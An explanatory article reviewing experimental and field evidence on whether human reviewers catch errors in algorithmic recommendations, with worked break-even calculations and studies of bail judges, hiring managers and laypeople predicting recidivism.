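# Do Human Reviewers Catch Algorithmic Errors? The Experimental and Field Evidence

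## What does it mean for a reviewer to catch an error?

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a computer program assesses a case and a person makes the final decision. A risk tool scores a defendant before a bail hearing, and a judge decides on release. Other programs rank job applicants, grade loan applications or mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a recruiter, loan officer or radiologist accepts or changes the result. The recommendation is the program's output, whether a score, a label or a proposed decision. The reviewer is the person with authority to accept or change it, and an override is a final decision that differs from it. Banks count overrides the same way. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), a paper on credit ratings, defines the override rate as the share of rating actions in which the final grade differs from the proposed one.

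Law and policy rely on the reviewer to correct the program's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, the overseers are responsible for detecting errors and discriminatory results. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned that organizations and the people affected may wrongly assume that a human operator will notice and deal with every anomaly.

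### Four outcomes

A recommendation is correct or wrong, and the reviewer keeps or overturns it, so there are four possible outcomes. If the reviewer keeps a correct recommendation, nothing changes. A reviewer who overturns a correct one introduces an error that the algorithm alone would not have made. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer who keeps it has missed the error, and one who corrects it has caught the error.

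Three rates determine how often each outcome occurs. The algorithm's error rate, e, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. Most algorithms in use are right far more often than wrong, so even a small f applies to many cases.

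A catch rate is not very informative on its own, because a reviewer who overturned every decision would catch every error but also reverse every correct decision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example from memory research. Someone shown 25 familiar faces can get a perfect score by answering "yes" each time, even if they remember none of them. This stops working once the test includes unfamiliar faces.

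Calculating any of the three rates also requires a way to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Often the outcome needed to do this is visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions, such as defendants whom the judge released (the problem of selective labels). *Bounds for rating override rates* also assumes that every rating model makes some unavoidable errors, because defaults are unpredictable. Reviewers can catch such errors only by luck, so a catch rate well below 100 percent need not mean they were careless.

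### The break-even error rate

Suppose the decision is yes or no, so that overturning a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. Before review, a share e of decisions is wrong. The reviewer removes e × h of these errors and adds (1 − e) × f new ones. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

Collecting the terms in e gives e × (h + f) > f, or

e > f / (h + f).

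The right-hand side is the break-even error rate, at which the reviewer corrects as many errors as they add. Suppose a reviewer catches 40 percent of wrong recommendations, wrongly overturns 5 percent of correct ones, and reviews 1,000 cases from each of two algorithms.

| Cases out of 1,000 | Algorithm wrong 10% of the time | Algorithm wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, kept | 855 | 760 |
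| Correct, overturned (new error) | 45 | 40 |
| Wrong, corrected | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong, kept (missed error) | 60 | 120 |
| Errors before review | 100 | 200 |
| Errors after review | 105 | 160 |

When the algorithm is wrong in 20 percent of cases, review reduces errors by a fifth. When it is wrong in 10 percent, the same reviewer working in the same way slightly increases them, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly override. Review breaks even when the algorithm's error rate is 0.05 / 0.45, or 11.1 percent.

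*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses another form of the same accounting, for corrections to majority votes rather than for human reviewers. The change in accuracy equals the override rate multiplied by a difference: the share of overrides that turn a wrong answer right, minus the share that turn a right answer wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, these shares add up to one, so review helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 40 of 85 overrides are right with the better algorithm, and 80 of 120 with the weaker one. With more than two options, such as a list of possible diagnoses, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so a catch should count only if the reviewer ends at the right answer.

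*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which 373 participants were shown a fictitious classifier's verdicts and asked to judge whether written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. The classifier was right 54 percent of the time for one group and 89 percent of the time for the other. Leaving the final judgment to people either worsened the classifier's performance or made no difference. Unlike the reviewer in the example, participants followed the accurate classifier more than the inaccurate one. But the more confident the classifier was in a verdict, the more they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied.

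A larger body of data supports the same conclusion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. In about 21 percent of all cases it was right and the person initially disagreed, and people then adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. In about 13 percent of cases it was wrong and the person initially disagreed, and people kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they wrongly overrule the AI in roughly 14 of every hundred cases and rightly overrule it in 10. In the formula, f (the share of correct AI answers they overrule) is then about 18 percent and h (the share of AI errors they catch) about 45 percent. Review would break even at an AI error rate of about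 29 percent, which is above the actual rate of 23 percent. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from very different tasks, but it shows how people can reject four-fifths of the bad advice they initially disagree with and still do worse overall than the AI alone.

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. To drop that assumption, let B be the harm that a typical correction prevents, and C the harm from a typical error that the reviewer adds. Review is then worthwhile if e × h × B > (1 − e) × f × C, and the break-even rate becomes (f × C) / (h × B + f × C). Suppose a missed tumor is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and a radiologist with the h and f of the example checks only scans that the algorithm marked as clear. Each catch finds a tumor and each wrongful override causes a false alarm, so the break-even rate drops to 4 percent. If the radiologist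 instead checks only scans that the algorithm marked as suspicious, each catch prevents a false alarm and each wrongful override misses a tumor, so the break-even rate rises to 27 percent. Review by the same person can therefore be worthwhile for one kind of recommendation and not for the other.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for overriding

Both h and f depend on how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones and on how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer acts. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s, separates these two factors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to the supervision of AI, with an error in the system's output as the signal people have to detect.

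In the simplest version of the model, every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong recommendations sits higher than the curve for correct ones, though the two overlap. The reviewer overrides whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

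d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For the reviewer in the example, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.4. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones at all. In the data of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. That corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4 in telling good opposing advice from bad.

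Reviewers with the same d′ can have many different combinations of h and f. With the same sensitivity of 1.4, a more suspicious reviewer could catch 60 percent of errors while overturning 13 percent of correct recommendations, and a more reluctant one could catch 19 percent while overturning about 1 percent. Overall accuracy does not separate sensitivity from threshold. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one person gets 84 percent of a memory test right and another gets 74 percent, but both have a d′ of 2.0. The second person scores lower only because they say "yes" too readily. In these terms, automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, is a threshold that is too high, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, is a threshold that is too low.

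The reviewer in the worked example catches 40 percent of errors and overturns 5 percent of correct decisions, which is almost exactly the best that a d′ of 1.4 allows when the algorithm errs 20 percent of the time. When the error rate falls to 10 percent, the reviewer should require stronger evidence before overriding the algorithm. The best threshold would then catch 19 percent of errors and overturn 1 percent of correct decisions, turning 100 errors into about 91 instead of 105. The harm in the table therefore comes from the reviewer keeping the same threshold after the algorithm improved. If the algorithm errs in 2 percent of cases, even the ideal threshold removes only about one error per 8,000 cases, which would hardly justify the reviewer's time. These figures also assume that d′ stays at 1.4, but the errors that remain in a better algorithm may well be harder to spot.

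The best threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person working with an automated classifier. The ideal user in this model applies a different threshold to each of the classifier's two possible answers. Likewise, the radiologist above would need little doubt to question a "clear" result but much more to dismiss a "suspicious" one.

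### Private information, noise and the broken leg

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) explains why a judge reviewing an algorithm's recommendations can have some sensitivity. The algorithm predicts from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge can use those facts too, but also sees things that the data leave out, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. Facts available to the reviewer but not to the algorithm are called private information, or soft information in lending. Human predictions also contain noise, meaning variation unrelated to the outcome, for instance because the judge is tired. Noise affects correct and wrong recommendations alike, so a reviewer who acted on noise alone would have equal h and f, a d′ of zero and a break-even rate of 50 percent. Such a reviewer would improve only an algorithm that was wrong more often than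 right.

The classic argument for allowing overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgment with statistical formulas in the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can recognize one and see that it will almost certainly keep the professor at home.

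Most exceptions are less clear than that. Remorse in a courtroom may be private information about a defendant's future conduct, or it may be feigned, and the judge has to decide which without physical evidence such as a cast. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the early evidence in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who could depart from a formula found too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones.

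Extra information does not guarantee better predictions either. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared human judgment with a formula. In most of them, the humans had all the information the formula had and more. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies, about equally well in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. In one study from 1943, counselors predicted the grades of college freshmen after reading their files and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude test score and high school grades matched the counselors for women and beat them for men.

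### Better than what?

Those 136 studies compare a person with a formula. They do not show what happens when the person sees the formula's answer and may overrule it. Judging that result requires a baseline, and the three possible baselines can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

A court considering a risk tool needs to know whether judges decide better with its recommendations than without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) made this comparison for the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool, and found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. When a policy adds a reviewer as a safeguard, the reviewer and algorithm together should be compared with the algorithm alone, as in the break-even formula. The most demanding baseline is whichever performs better alone, the person or the algorithm. Researchers call it complementarity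 when the two together beat that baseline.

In-Mind describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right for 90 percent of patients, supervised by doctors who are right for 80 percent. Suppose that together they reach 86 percent. They are then six points more accurate than the doctors alone but four points less accurate than the system alone. Complementarity would require more than 90 percent. If the errors of doctor and system are independent, the two will disagree about 260 of every 1,000 patients in a yes-or-no diagnosis. The system is right about 180 of these and the doctor about 80. A doctor who always overrules the system ends up with 200 errors instead of the system's 100. To do better than the system, the doctor has to overrule it correctly more often than incorrectly, which is hard because the system is right in about 70 percent of the disagreements.

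Besides accuracy, another reason to keep a reviewer is that patients and defendants may want someone who can hear an objection or answer for the decision. None of the three baselines measures that. But where the purpose is to reduce errors, a reviewer who passes the break-even point may still not be enough to justify using the algorithm. If a reviewer reduces an algorithm's errors from 200 to 160 but would have made only 120 working alone, the institution would do better to switch the algorithm off.

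## How can researchers tell whether an override was right?

Override rates alone do not show whether human review works. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city who saw a risk tool's recommendation before each decision. The judges departed from it in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those whom it recommended detaining. These figures could come from judges who correct many of the tool's errors, who add many errors of their own, or who want to detain more or fewer defendants than the tool's designers did.

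A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because people often reach the recommended decision on their own. In a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers recorded the tool's recommendation even when the judge did not see it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when it was hidden and about 25 percent when it was shown, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool.

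To judge whether an override was right, researchers need to know what the reviewer was trying to achieve and how the case would have turned out if the reviewer had followed the algorithm, but field data often include neither.

### Selective labels

Researchers can see the results of some overrides but not others, a problem known as selective labels. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended detaining, court records show how that person behaved, but if the judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. Lenders likewise never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and employers never learn how long an unsuccessful candidate would have stayed.

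Researchers can safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score only if judges choose among people with that score for reasons unrelated to their future conduct. A judge who has useful private information doesn't choose that way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of a Virginia sentencing tool that used this assumption to fill in the missing outcomes. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading when they ignore information that judges saw but the data don't include.

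Researchers can badly misjudge whether overrides were right. In a hypothetical example, a risk tool recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants, and the judge also releases 800, but not the same ones. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

| Tool recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Would commit misconduct if released | Visible in the records? |
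|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 700 | 70 | Yes |
| Release | Detain | 100 | 40 | No |
| Detain | Release | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | 100 | 30 | No |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 90 commit misconduct, or 11.25 percent. To estimate how the tool would have done alone, a researcher takes the 10 percent misconduct rate among the 700 low-risk defendants whose outcomes are visible and applies it to all 800. The tool then appears to beat the judge by 1.25 percentage points. But the tool's 800 would also have included the 40 cases of misconduct in the second row, for a total of 110 and a rate of 13.75 percent. The judge may have read that many of the people in that row had threatened a witness. The overrides prevented 20 cases of misconduct, but the naive comparison makes them look like a failure.

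If the judge had picked those 100 people at random, the visible records would be the same, but about 10 of the 100 would have committed misconduct and the naive comparison would have been correct.

### Unmeasured aims

An override can also look wrong because the researcher scores it against a goal the reviewer did not have. A sentencing judge may weigh retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of a new crime, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender does not necessarily mean the judge mispredicted that risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

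Researchers often study bail partly because bail decisions have narrower aims. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Even there, a judge might worry much more about violence than about missed court dates, and so look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally. A judge might also favor certain defendants for legally forbidden reasons. That judge would still do worse than the algorithm at the judge's legal task, but not because of poor prediction.

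Researchers can test for this by repeating the analysis with other outcomes. Angelova and colleagues separately tried missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, as well as a measure that weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. They also split the cases by the defendant's race, age and education, and by the severity of the charge. Their conclusions changed little. These checks can't cover an aim that nobody recorded, and the recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that rearrest figures depend on how many crimes people report and how many police officers are there to respond.

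### Planting the errors

Planted-error experiments avoid both problems. Researchers collect cases with known answers, such as old scans with a confirmed diagnosis, so the outcome is known whatever the participant decides. They attach a recommendation to each case, making some of them wrong on purpose. Participants see the case and the recommendation and give a final answer. Researchers use these answers to calculate the catch rate, h, and the wrongful override rate, f. A second group works without recommendations to show how well people do on their own. Researchers can also set the participants' goal by paying them for accuracy.

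No other design measures h and f so directly, but the results are hard to apply to real work because the researchers also choose how often the algorithm is wrong. To gather enough errors to count, they may make half of the recommendations wrong, when a real system might err in a tenth of cases. Suppose the ideal reviewer from the signal detection model has a sensitivity of 1.4. If half of the recommendations are wrong, that reviewer should be suspicious, and catches 76 percent of errors while overturning 24 percent of correct recommendations. At those rates, a system that errs in 10 percent of cases would get 76 corrections and 218 new errors per 1,000 cases. But the same reviewer should use a higher threshold for overriding such a system, and would then make about 19 corrections and 10 new errors.

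Researchers can reduce this problem by giving different groups algorithms of different accuracy, as the lie-detection experiment with the fictitious classifier did. They also have to decide where in the sequence of cases the errors fall. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it too little later. An obvious error in the third case could therefore raise both h and f for the rest of the session.

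The stakes are artificial too. A participant who misjudges a fictional defendant loses at most a small bonus, whereas a judge may face a public scandal. Laboratory cases also contain less information than real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in many experiments on crime prediction, participants read a short description containing the same facts that the algorithm uses. Participants therefore cannot spot a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. They also don't see the police reports and victim statements that may distract a real judge. Leaving out private information makes human review look worse than it is, but leaving out distractions makes it look better, so the net bias is hard to predict.

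The design fails if people respond differently to planted errors than to an algorithm's natural ones. Swapping the labels "high risk" and "low risk", for example, creates glaring mistakes, while a good algorithm's own mistakes tend to occur in cases that look ordinary.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

For real court decisions, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Take a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants. Rank the same defendants by risk score and imagine releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores instead. The measure is

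Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. If Δ is positive, the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made decisions less accurate. If it is negative, they made them more accurate. In the example above, Δ is 11.25 − 13.75, or −2.5 percentage points.

Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency, because a judge can then move Δ only by ranking defendants differently from the algorithm. Suppose a stricter judge trusts the scores completely but releases only the 700 defendants with the lowest scores, overriding 100 of the algorithm's recommendations to release. These 700 will probably commit less misconduct than the algorithm's 800 because they are a safer group, so comparing the two groups would make the judge's strictness look like skill. At a release rate of 70 percent, however, the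 algorithm would release the same 700 people, so Δ is zero.

Court records contain the first term of the formula but not the second, because some of the people whom the algorithm would release are in jail. Other judges' decisions can supply the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same idea, that a person whose outcome is missing under one decision-maker might have had a visible outcome under another. About 60 judges worked in rotation in the city's bail court, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore faced a similar mix of defendants within a given shift, and differences between judges' results reflect the judges' decisions.

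The researchers start with all defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff. For each judge, they calculate the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. If a judge released everyone in the group, that judge's results would show the group's true misconduct rate. If no judge did, the researchers fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Suppose the misconduct rate in the example's low-risk group is 10.75 percent for judges who release 90 percent of the group and 12.25 percent for those who release 95 percent. The line reaches 13.75 percent at full release, which is the true rate for all 800 defendants. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a series of cutoffs and joined the results to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in their data.

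Without using near-random assignment, researchers can learn almost nothing from the data. They could assume that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the best case for the algorithm, or that all of them would have, the worst case. In the example, the algorithm's rate could then be anywhere from 8.75 to 21.25 percent, a range that includes the judge's 11.25 percent. When Angelova and colleagues applied these extremes to their 62 judges, the share who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent. Their extrapolation put it at 90 percent.

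The results depend on the line's shape and how far it has to extend. For defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, a straight line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent, and a more flexible one gave 12.8 percent. The line extends only a short way for low-risk defendants, because at the lower scores there was generally at least one judge who released everybody. Extending it is riskier for people whom nearly every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if humans all decide a type of case the same way, its outcome never appears in the data, and nothing can be learned about it without further assumptions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also used judges of differing leniency in a 2018 study of bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the study simulated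 the results under several assumptions about what the judges had seen.

The method also cannot reliably grade an individual judge. If a judge hears 100 cases and releases 83 people, chance alone can easily shift the measured misconduct rate by four percentage points. Angelova and colleagues therefore correct for this kind of error and estimate the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm, but do not publish a verdict on each judge.

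The design would fail if court staff steered difficult defendants to particular judges, because differences in results would no longer reflect the judges' decisions. It would also fail if the relationship between release and misconduct changed sharply beyond the most lenient judges, because the extended line would then miss the true rate. The design does not assume that all judges are equally skilled. Earlier methods often did, which would have ruled out the differences the researchers wanted to measure.

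### Showing the recommendation at random

The comparison at equal release rates is between a judge who uses the algorithm and the algorithm alone, so it cannot show how the same judge would have decided without the algorithm. To learn that, the Dane County researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyzes 1,891 cases from this experiment. In each case, the judge either released the arrested person on a signature, without payment, or required cash bail. A decision counts as an error if the judge releases someone on a signature who then commits misconduct, or requires cash bail from someone who would not have committed misconduct if released on a signature.

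The experiment can show how much the second kind of error changed, even though selective labels hide the error itself. Random assignment makes the share of people who would behave well if released on a signature the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people either gets a signature release, which researchers can see in the records, or faces bail that the records can't reveal as needless. So if the share of people who are released on a signature and behave well is higher in one group, the share facing needless bail must be lower there by the same amount.

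Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750 people on a signature, of whom 150 commit misconduct and 600 do not. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 130 commit misconduct and 610 do not. The recommendation has therefore prevented 20 harmful releases and 10 needless bail decisions, or 3 errors per 100 cases. The total number of errors is still unknown, because it depends on how many people would have behaved well if released. If 700 in each group would have, errors fell from 250 to 220, and if 800 would have, they fell from 350 to 320, a difference of 30 in both cases. Researchers can also weight the two changes differently if they count one kind of error as more harmful.

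The algorithm alone is harder to assess because no group of defendants received its decisions automatically. When judge and algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so the case does not affect the comparison. When the judge releases someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, researchers can observe whether that person commits misconduct. They cannot tell whether people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not would have committed misconduct if released. These people made up 7.4 percent of the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. If such a person would have committed misconduct, the judge was right and the algorithm wrong. If not, the algorithm was right and the judge wrong. The gap between their error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range almost 15 percentage points wide. The researchers narrow the range somewhat by using the cases in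 which the judge did not see the recommendation and the recorded facts of each case, but they cannot reduce it to a single value. If the whole range falls on one side of zero, it still shows whether the judge or the algorithm has the lower error rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range of possible values when the judge has information that the algorithm lacks.

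The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous, some might behave differently. It also assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case does not change how the judge decides later ones. That is a strong assumption when the judge sees a recommendation in every second case for months. A judge who learned from the scores which facts predict misconduct would also decide better when the score was hidden. The difference between the groups would then shrink, and the experiment would understate the tool's benefit.

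Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing case by case gives biased results when reviewers change with exposure, for instance by growing too trusting or starting to ignore alerts. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with this problem. In Dane County, researchers tested for such effects and found none, but they acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect them. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing people instead of cases. Some reviewers would always have the algorithm, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing these groups would show how the effect changes as reviewers get used to the algorithm, and whether they decide worse once it is gone. Such a trial needs many reviewers, and a single courthouse may have only a few.

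### Comparing managers with similar applicants

Companies seldom assign applicants to managers at random or hide test results from half the managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses ordinary personnel records from 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed, because turnover was high and training was expensive.

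Each hire counts as one exception for every better-rated applicant in the same pool who goes unhired. A pool consists of the applicants whom one manager is considering at one location in one month. Because some pools offer more opportunities for exceptions than others, the exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager hires 3 greens and 1 yellow from a pool of 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants. The yellow was hired ahead of the 7 remaining greens, which makes 7 exceptions. The largest possible number is 60, which would result from hiring 4 reds ahead of the 15 better-rated applicants. The manager's exception rate is therefore 7/60, or about 12 percent.

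Hoffman and colleagues compare managers at the same location whose applicant pools had a similar size and mix of test ratings. If managers made exceptions to the ratings only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Their hires actually left sooner, so bias or mistaken judgment must account for at least some of the exceptions. The comparison uses only people who were hired, so the researchers don't have to guess how long rejected applicants would have stayed.

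One weakness is that the records show hires but not job offers. A manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has turned the job down appears to have overruled the test. If good applicants are most likely to decline jobs at unattractive workplaces, where staff also quit quickly, exceptions and short stays will be correlated even if the managers' judgment is sound. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The design would also fail if some managers regularly received green applicants who were weaker than their rating suggested, because hiring a yellow applicant would then be sensible.

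The researchers also found a partial way around selective labels. Some green applicants whom a manager passed over in one month were hired later at the same location, so the researchers could compare their length of stay with that of the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. To see whether managers were choosing faster workers over those who would stay longer, the researchers examined output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of the hires.

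Even if all these assumptions hold, the method compares managers with one another, not with the test. It can show that managers who make many exceptions choose worse than those who make few. But those who make few might still choose better than the test would alone, so the result does not by itself justify banning exceptions.

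## Can laypeople spot errors in risk predictions?

Much of the laboratory research on human review uses members of the public, because researchers can recruit hundreds of them online and pay them for accuracy. Participants typically read a short profile of a real defendant, borrower or student and predict what that person went on to do.

### Predicting without help

A reviewer who has only the facts the algorithm uses can correct it only by interpreting them better in at least some cases. A 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid suggested that ordinary people might be able to do this. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, with details such as age, sex, current charge and past offenses. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit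 another crime within two years, earned money for accuracy, and learned after every answer whether it was right. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use.

Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed the data and found that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 percent. A majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67 percent of the time, but a bail hearing has only one judge. Bansak also treated the share of the 20 who predicted a new crime as a probability. These probabilities were too often close to 0 or 100 percent, and simple statistical models trained on similar facts gave more reliable ones.

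*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people, who also judged 50 defendants each and earned $1 plus up to $5 for accuracy. The result held under the original conditions, where participants were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Without feedback, participants were still right 62 percent of the time.

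But those conditions favored people, because 48 percent of defendants in the original data reoffended, so someone who assumed roughly even odds was not far off. When participants had to predict violent crime, for which 11 percent of the defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People were right 83 percent of the time by the end of the session if they received feedback, and 60 percent if they did not. They predicted far too many violent rearrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these were. Anyone who answered "no" every time would have matched COMPAS. Feedback helped people correct their overprediction, but judges seldom get any, because they may never find out what happened to the people they released.

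Extra information hardly helped participants either. For two other groups of offenders, Lin and colleagues gave some participants descriptions covering ten risk factors, including employment and substance use. In one group, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58 percent of the people who later returned to custody, compared with 50 percent expected in a random half. The half rated riskiest by an established risk tool contained 74 percent, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' own statistical model contained 80 percent. The extra information did improve the model's ranking. Scientific American reported that researchers who had worked on an earlier study contested the results.

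### Predicting with advice

People who predict poorly on their own might still notice an algorithm's errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Participants first predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They then saw a computer program's prediction, learned that the program was right 68 percent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in only a minority of cases, but many may already have agreed with the program, so this doesn't show that they ignored it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues thought the program's 32 percent error rate had made people cautious. Agudo and colleagues suspected that committing to an answer first had also made people less willing to change it.

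Agudo and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they judge a case before seeing an AI system's rating or after. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants rated the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low before seeing the system's rating, and the other half saw the system's rating first. In the third case, 66 percent of those who judged first gave the right answer initially, but only 43 percent did so when they then had to confirm or change the system's rating. Among those who saw the system's rating first, 34 percent corrected it.

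Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. Another 67 rejected it but chose "medium", so counting every rejection as a catch would greatly overstate their success. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and the researchers removed all ambiguous testimony. Wrong advice still influenced people when the evidence against it was plain. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the system suggested guilt, people who had seen the system's rating first put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not yet seen it.

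Real algorithms make less obvious mistakes. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), built one algorithm to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and another to predict whether borrowers would default. They recruited 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk for the first task and 732 for the second. Each participant read 40 profiles, which contained all the facts that the algorithm used, and estimated the risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The pay was $2 plus up to $2 for accuracy. The score for each prediction was

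1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50 percent always scores 0.75.

| Who predicted, and how | Pretrial score | Loan score |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the algorithm's prediction, plus the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
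| People with the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who answered first, then saw the prediction and answered again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Advice made people more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the algorithm in every version of the experiment. Without advice, people in the pretrial task scored no better than someone who answered 50 percent every time. About 32 percent of the defendants and 26 percent of the borrowers had bad outcomes, so someone who ignored the profiles and always answered 30 percent would have scored about 0.78 for defendants and 0.81 for borrowers. People who simply saw the algorithm's prediction scored slightly lower. Much of their improvement may therefore have come from a better sense of the average risk, not of which people were risky.

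Green and Chen also tested whether participants knew when to trust the algorithm. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the algorithm did better for some than for others. Participants for whom it did better did not rate it as more accurate, and those who were more confident in their own predictions were not more accurate. In some versions of the experiment, participants rated the algorithm as less accurate when it had done better, and the more confident participants made less accurate predictions.

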